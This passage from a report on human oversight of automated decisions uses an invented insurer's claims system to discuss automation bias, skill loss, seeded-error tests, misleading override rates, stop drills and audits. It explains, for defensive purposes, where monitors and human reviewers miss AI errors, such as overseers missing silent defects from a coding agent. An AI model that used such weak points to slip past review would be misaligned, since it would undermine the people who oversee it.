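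Human review may not have declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it.

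He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Claims review needs the same planning. If the insurer doubled its volume to 4,000 claims a day, the monitor would raise 484 alerts, and checking them would take 25 reviewers instead of 13.

### Loss of skill

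The idea that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. An automated system takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the unusual cases. Those cases need the most skill, but people no longer do the routine work that kept their skills up. As the system improves, they get even less practice for when it fails. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, a working group calls such issues in AI oversight "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

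The insurer's first reviewers would be former claims handlers who know what storm damage looks like, but their successors might never have decided a claim without the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such people may never become expert enough to oversee the work.

The evidence that using AI erodes skills is weaker than the argument that it does. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats skill loss among doctors as a long-term risk, not a direct result of using AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a claims reviewer will forget how to assess a roof. Precautions are still sensible, since an organisation might discover the loss only when the system fails. Bosch and colleagues' model of trustworthy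 AI use rates the sustainability of staff skills separately from human oversight, so a company can have good oversight today while losing the skilled staff it will need later.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose organisational measures including training, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation, shared shifts and incentives that reward careful review. Evidence on how well these measures work over months or years is scarce. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), most studies of people working with AI are short laboratory experiments.

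**Training on real failures.** The AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but it does not specify how to train them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases the system is known to have got wrong. People who see only correct outputs, as the radiologists did at the start of the mammogram experiment, learn to trust the system. The insurer could give each new reviewer 40 old claims, 12 of them wrongly decided, and reveal the right answer after each one. Reviewers should then keep getting feedback on real cases, which the recruiters and lenders also wanted.

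A short course is unlikely to be enough to prepare overseers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 reviewers of scientific papers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors before training, and short training improved this only modestly. Professional experience may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among the more advanced trainees. The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions, but the result is a reason to recruit experienced claims handlers as reviewers.

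**Rotation.** Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of an agent's work, but they did not test this. Their data suggest that moving a reviewer from one AI system to another may not help. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents, and the figure for the fourth was too uncertain to be useful. The insurer should therefore rotate reviewers into different work, such as deciding claims from scratch or phoning customers. The drawback is that the insurer has to train more people, and each of them spends less time learning the system's typical mistakes.

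**Protected time.** The staffing calculation is the best argument for protected time, since nobody can examine five photos and a policy in under four minutes. Evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect depends on the task. More time may not help a reviewer who has stopped looking closely, so Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks. Managers could give reviewers a break when they miss a seeded error (a known mistake placed among real cases).

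**Manual practice.** Reviewers can prepare for a suspension of the system by deciding a few claims each week without its output. Four claims a week at 12 minutes each take 48 minutes, only about 3% of a reviewer's 25 review hours. There is little direct evidence on how much practice is enough, so the insurer could compare reviewers' unaided decisions from year to year and add practice claims if the decisions get worse.

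Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the system's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, who identified something themselves before receiving AI advice. The rates of automation bias were 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other, far below the effect in the mammogram experiment. The tasks in the two experiments were too different to attribute the lower rates to the order alone. Recording a decision first takes longer, so the insurer might reserve it for large refusals.

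A system that is good at identifying its doubtful cases needs less human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. With 2,000 claims a day, that difference would be 192 reviews a day, or about 38 hours of work. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers how much review a system needs to reach a given reliability, as well as how accurate it is.

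An insurer with only three reviewers should also switch to the monitor's high threshold, which would cut alerts from 242 to 94 a day and increase the time available to review each one from 3.7 to 9.6 minutes.

People overseeing AI agents can approve a whole plan before it starts or review related actions together, instead of reviewing each step separately. They should also be able to edit a proposed action, because a reviewer who can only accept or reject may accept a plan that is not quite right.

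**Targets that do not reward speed.** Robodebt's volume targets and the software company's goal of doubling completed changes rewarded output without measuring how carefully people checked it. No experiment described here compares targets for overseers, so the case against rewarding speed rests on such examples and on the interviews in which professionals put their company's interests first. If the insurer praises reviewers for clearing 40 alerts a day, they will reasonably conclude that it wants them to decide quickly.

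Paying reviewers for each override would be a mistake too. They would report more errors without getting better at recognising them, and they would change some correct decisions to wrong ones. The insurer should judge reviewers on the wrong decisions they correct and the correct ones they leave alone, using cases where it knows the right answer. It should hold the head of claims to the same results, because the head of claims sets the caseload.

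## Testing whether the oversight works

Proving that a control exists is much easier than proving that it reduces harm. Poland's employment services could have shown an auditor the override function and the rule that let advisers use it, but the auditor could not have learned from either how many wrong classifications the advisers corrected. The invented insurer could produce training certificates, a responsibility matrix and a stop switch without knowing how many wrong decisions still reach its customers.

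### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of testing oversight. In the first, an auditor works through a checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act, with items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

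A checklist takes little effort, but an overseer who catches nothing could pass every item. An empirical test measures what the overseer achieves, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and a result from a hospital may not hold at an insurer. It is also unclear when to repeat a test, for example whether to do so after every update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which is used where the checklist gives no clear result. However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it is more useful for ruling arrangements out. For example, if reviewers have no authority to override the AI, a test of how well they spot errors can wait. An arrangement that passes every item on the checklist still needs the empirical test.

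The organisation should choose its pass mark before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its design afterwards as the best possible. The insurer's board might require the monitor and the reviewers together to correct at least half of all wrong decisions.

Oversight needs to be tested because overseers can be confident even when it is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

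### Seeded errors

Seeded errors make an empirical test affordable, because the organisation already knows where the mistakes are. At the insurer, internal audit could run the test like this:

1. Choose old claims whose right answer is certain, for example because an expert later inspected the house, and change the personal details.
2. Attach a wrong decision of a kind the system really makes, such as a refusal that overlooks the fourth photo.
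3. Add five of these claims a day to the reviewers' queue for ten days. They look like any other alert, and only internal audit knows which they are.
4. Block their effects. The payment and letter software ignores any claim with a hidden test mark, and analysts leave these claims out of the error statistics.
5. Record whether the reviewer corrected the decision, then reveal the test so that the reviewer can learn from it.

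AESIA recommends a similar tool, a "forced error" mode that the provider builds and the deployer uses before launch and in training. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the correct dose. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they would on a busy ward. The insurer can test reviewers during normal work because it can reliably stop a fake payment.

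Many airports also test X-ray screeners during normal work. Their software inserts stored images of guns, bombs or knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to report one and hardly ever find out how well they are doing. The fake threats help with both problems. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

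In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats that software inserted into X-ray images, within the range of about 80% to 90% found in earlier studies. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners may therefore catch some fakes because they look fake, and the 88% could overstate how many real weapons they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because most of the images looked realistic.

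The insurer can check whether its seeded errors are too easy. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on a system's own errors by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means the checker misses both kinds at the same rate, and a higher ratio means it misses the system's own errors more often. Ghanem developed the measure mainly for AI models that check each other's code, but notes that people also lose independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

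Suppose the insurer's reviewers miss 30% of seeded errors. Internal audit then re-examines 500 alerts the reviewers have already handled and finds 99 real errors, of which the reviewers missed 40, or about 40%. That is about 1.3 times the miss rate for seeded errors, so the seeded errors were too easy. At 12 minutes per alert, this check takes 100 hours, so the insurer might do it once a year and use seeded errors in between.

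### The end-to-end catch rate

If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 200 seeded errors. Fifty errors are also far too few to rank individual reviewers. Thirteen reviewers would get about four each, and someone who catches 70% in the long run would catch all four about 24% of the time and no more than one about 8% of the time.

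Reviewers can only correct the errors that reach them. The monitor flags 80% of wrong claims and the reviewers correct 70% of those, so the whole arrangement catches 80% × 70% = 56%. Of the 60 wrong decisions a day, the monitor misses 12 and the reviewers dismiss about 14, so about 26 take effect. Because the reviewers' rate is uncertain, the true overall catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The board's pass mark of 50% lies within that range, so the insurer needs more seeded errors to tell whether it has passed. If the reviewers do worse on real errors, as in the audit example, the overall catch rate falls to 48%, just below the pass mark.

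The monitor's 80% figure also needs checking. On a normal day the monitor leaves 1,758 claims unflagged, 12 of them wrong, and a random sample of 100 unflagged claims has only an even chance of including any of the 12. A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works. The insurer's daily sample of 200 claims already includes about 176 unflagged ones. Over 20 days, that gives 3,520 unflagged claims with about 24 errors, which is enough for a rough estimate.

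The staff who check that sample can miss errors too. If they also missed 30%, a true error rate of about 5.7% would be measured as 4%, the board's limit. Internal audit should therefore seed errors into the daily sample as well, or have a second person check some of the claims without seeing the first person's verdict.

Reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors but rejected 10% of the correct outputs. If the insurer's reviewers overrode 10% of the 194 correct decisions flagged each day, they would create 19 new errors while correcting 34. Daily errors would fall from 60 to 45, rather than to 26. The test queue therefore needs decisions known to be correct as well as seeded errors.

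Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI output contained a planted error and 17% when the output was correct. Many may have had no reason to revise because their first rating was already right. At the insurer, though, a reviewer who doubts a refusal but lets it stand has not helped the customer, so the test should count only corrected decisions.

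### Why override rates mislead

Organisations often track how many outputs their overseers override because the figure is easy to get from the log. It says little about the quality of the review, as three imaginary teams with the same 242 alerts show:

| Reviewers | Overrides a day | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 48 | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| As in the test | 53 | 34 | 19 | 45 |
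| Choosing at random | 53 | 11 | 42 | 91 |

All three teams override 20% to 22% of alerts. The first team prevents most of the harm, while the third makes the system worse than it would be with no reviewers.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an update cuts the claims system's error rate from 3% to 1%, so that it makes 20 errors a day and the monitor raises 214 alerts, 16 of them for real errors. Reviewers as accurate as before would correct about 11 errors and introduce about 20 new ones, and their override rate would drop from 22% to about 14%. They would now do more harm than good, because the system has improved while their accuracy has stayed the same, but a manager looking at the lower rate might suspect that they had become careless. The insurer could require a second person to confirm each override, or limit overrides to claims where the reviewer can point to specific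 evidence.

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. It therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption.

Some regulators' guidance treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are in effect automated. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that more overrides do not mean better decisions. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. Green argues that if a system needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

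Override rates are still useful for spotting where to look closer. If one reviewer overrides 2% of alerts and another overrides 30%, somebody should read a sample of cases from each. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

### Stop drills

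A stop procedure also needs a test, because the switch can work while the rest of the procedure fails. In a drill, the insurer's claims operations manager orders a real stop at a quiet hour without warning IT operations. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, a one-hour stop delays about 83 of them. An auditor records how long after the order the AI system makes its last decision, payments are put on hold, and staff decide their first claim themselves.

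Suppose that in a drill the system stops deciding claims after four minutes, but 11 payments ordered earlier still go out because nobody held them. The insurer would have missed this if it had only pressed the switch and watched the screen. It can now fix the fault and repeat the drill before an emergency.

Later drills should take away something that people rely on. One could take place while the manager is on leave, so that the deputy has to act. Another could last a full day, to show the insurer how many claims its staff can still decide without the system. A test alert on a Sunday evening would show whether anyone answers within 15 minutes and, if nobody does, whether the software suspends the system as planned. If stopping a system for practice would be too dangerous, as with an insulin pump in use, staff can rehearse on a copy or talk through the steps, but neither proves that the live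 switch works.

### Internal audit and maturity models

Internal audit is best placed to run these tests, because the head of claims would be assessing their own department's work. Auditors usually examine whether a control is well designed and then whether it operates as designed. For overrides, an auditor could take 30 from the log, trace each one to the payment or letter that followed, and ask reviewers in private whether a manager has ever discouraged them from overriding. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend later checks on reviewers' ability to change outcomes, the quality of their overrides and the reporting of near misses.

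Auditors can also work backwards from errors found months later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for research and code produced by AI. For each defect, the company records its severity, how long it went undiscovered and what human review the output had received. If a reviewer had approved most of the claims in which the insurer finds late errors, the review needs improvement, whereas if nobody had looked at them, the monitor needs improvement.

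Many organisations instead assess themselves with a maturity model, a scale that typically has five levels, from improvised to continuously improving. Bosch and colleagues criticise such models for giving an organisation a single level when its parts often operate at different ones. The insurer might deserve a 5 for logging but a 1 for the time it gives reviewers, and an average of 3 would hide the lack of review time that lets errors through.

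Two of the four researchers had previously published a five-level model, but the interviews changed their minds. Their new model rates eight dimensions separately and does not assume that a higher level is better. However, it is based on only 18 interviews, and nobody has yet shown that organisations with a well-matched profile have fewer failures. A maturity rating can help managers decide what to discuss, but they still need to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

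### Outside reviewers

Internal auditors still work for the organisation they examine, but some AI developers now face or invite outside review. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

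Ghanem describes how Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

The insurer could hire outside claims experts to decide a few hundred old claims without seeing the system's or the reviewers' verdicts. The group should include people from other backgrounds, such as a roofer or a building surveyor, who may notice damage that claims handlers overlook. For their work to be worth the fee, the contract should let the experts choose the claims and report directly to the board.

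### Whether oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress human discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume an ability to oversee AI that people mostly lack. In London, for instance, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches correct at three times the true rate.

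The more serious charge is that such policies make flawed systems acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, even if the checks achieve little. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, and that it must then be good enough to do so. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI developers offer a human in the loop as reassurance, with too little examination of what that involves.

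Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that human oversight counts as ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. That evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight after launch.

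One reply is that the evidence covers only part of what oversight can mean. Green uses the term for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision. That definition excludes an analyst who compares error rates between groups or a board that suspends a system. Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, and their definition would include Green's own proposal.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the research is mixed but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has settled what makes it effective. They argue that oversight works to the degree that the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so a failure where one of these was missing does not show that oversight cannot work elsewhere. People do sometimes catch errors; Green mentions that staff at a child welfare service in Allegheny County, in the US, overrode many of an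 algorithm's mistakes.

The four conditions help explain a poor test result, although they don't specify how much of each is enough. Suppose the log shows that the insurer's reviewers never opened the decisive photo for nine of the 15 seeded errors they missed. For another four, they opened it at the end of a long shift and dismissed it within seconds. For the remaining two, they tried to override, but the software rejected the change. The first group points to a problem with epistemic access, the second probably to one with self-control, and the third to one with causal power. A better screen would help with the first group but not the third.

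Green also argues that even perfect oversight would make it harder to object to a system whose purpose is unjust, such as accurate mass surveillance. Testing overseers with seeded errors can't address this problem. Whether to use such a system at all is a separate decision that should come before any such test.

Demanding evidence first could also keep companies from using helpful systems, especially small companies that cannot afford studies. Langer and colleagues raise a similar worry about unclear standards. But a basic test can be inexpensive. Before launch, the insurer could give its reviewers 50 wrong decisions and 50 correct ones, which would take 20 hours at 12 minutes each. Showing that oversight reduces harm over several years would be much harder, but without this basic test a company has little basis for presenting its reviewers as a safeguard.
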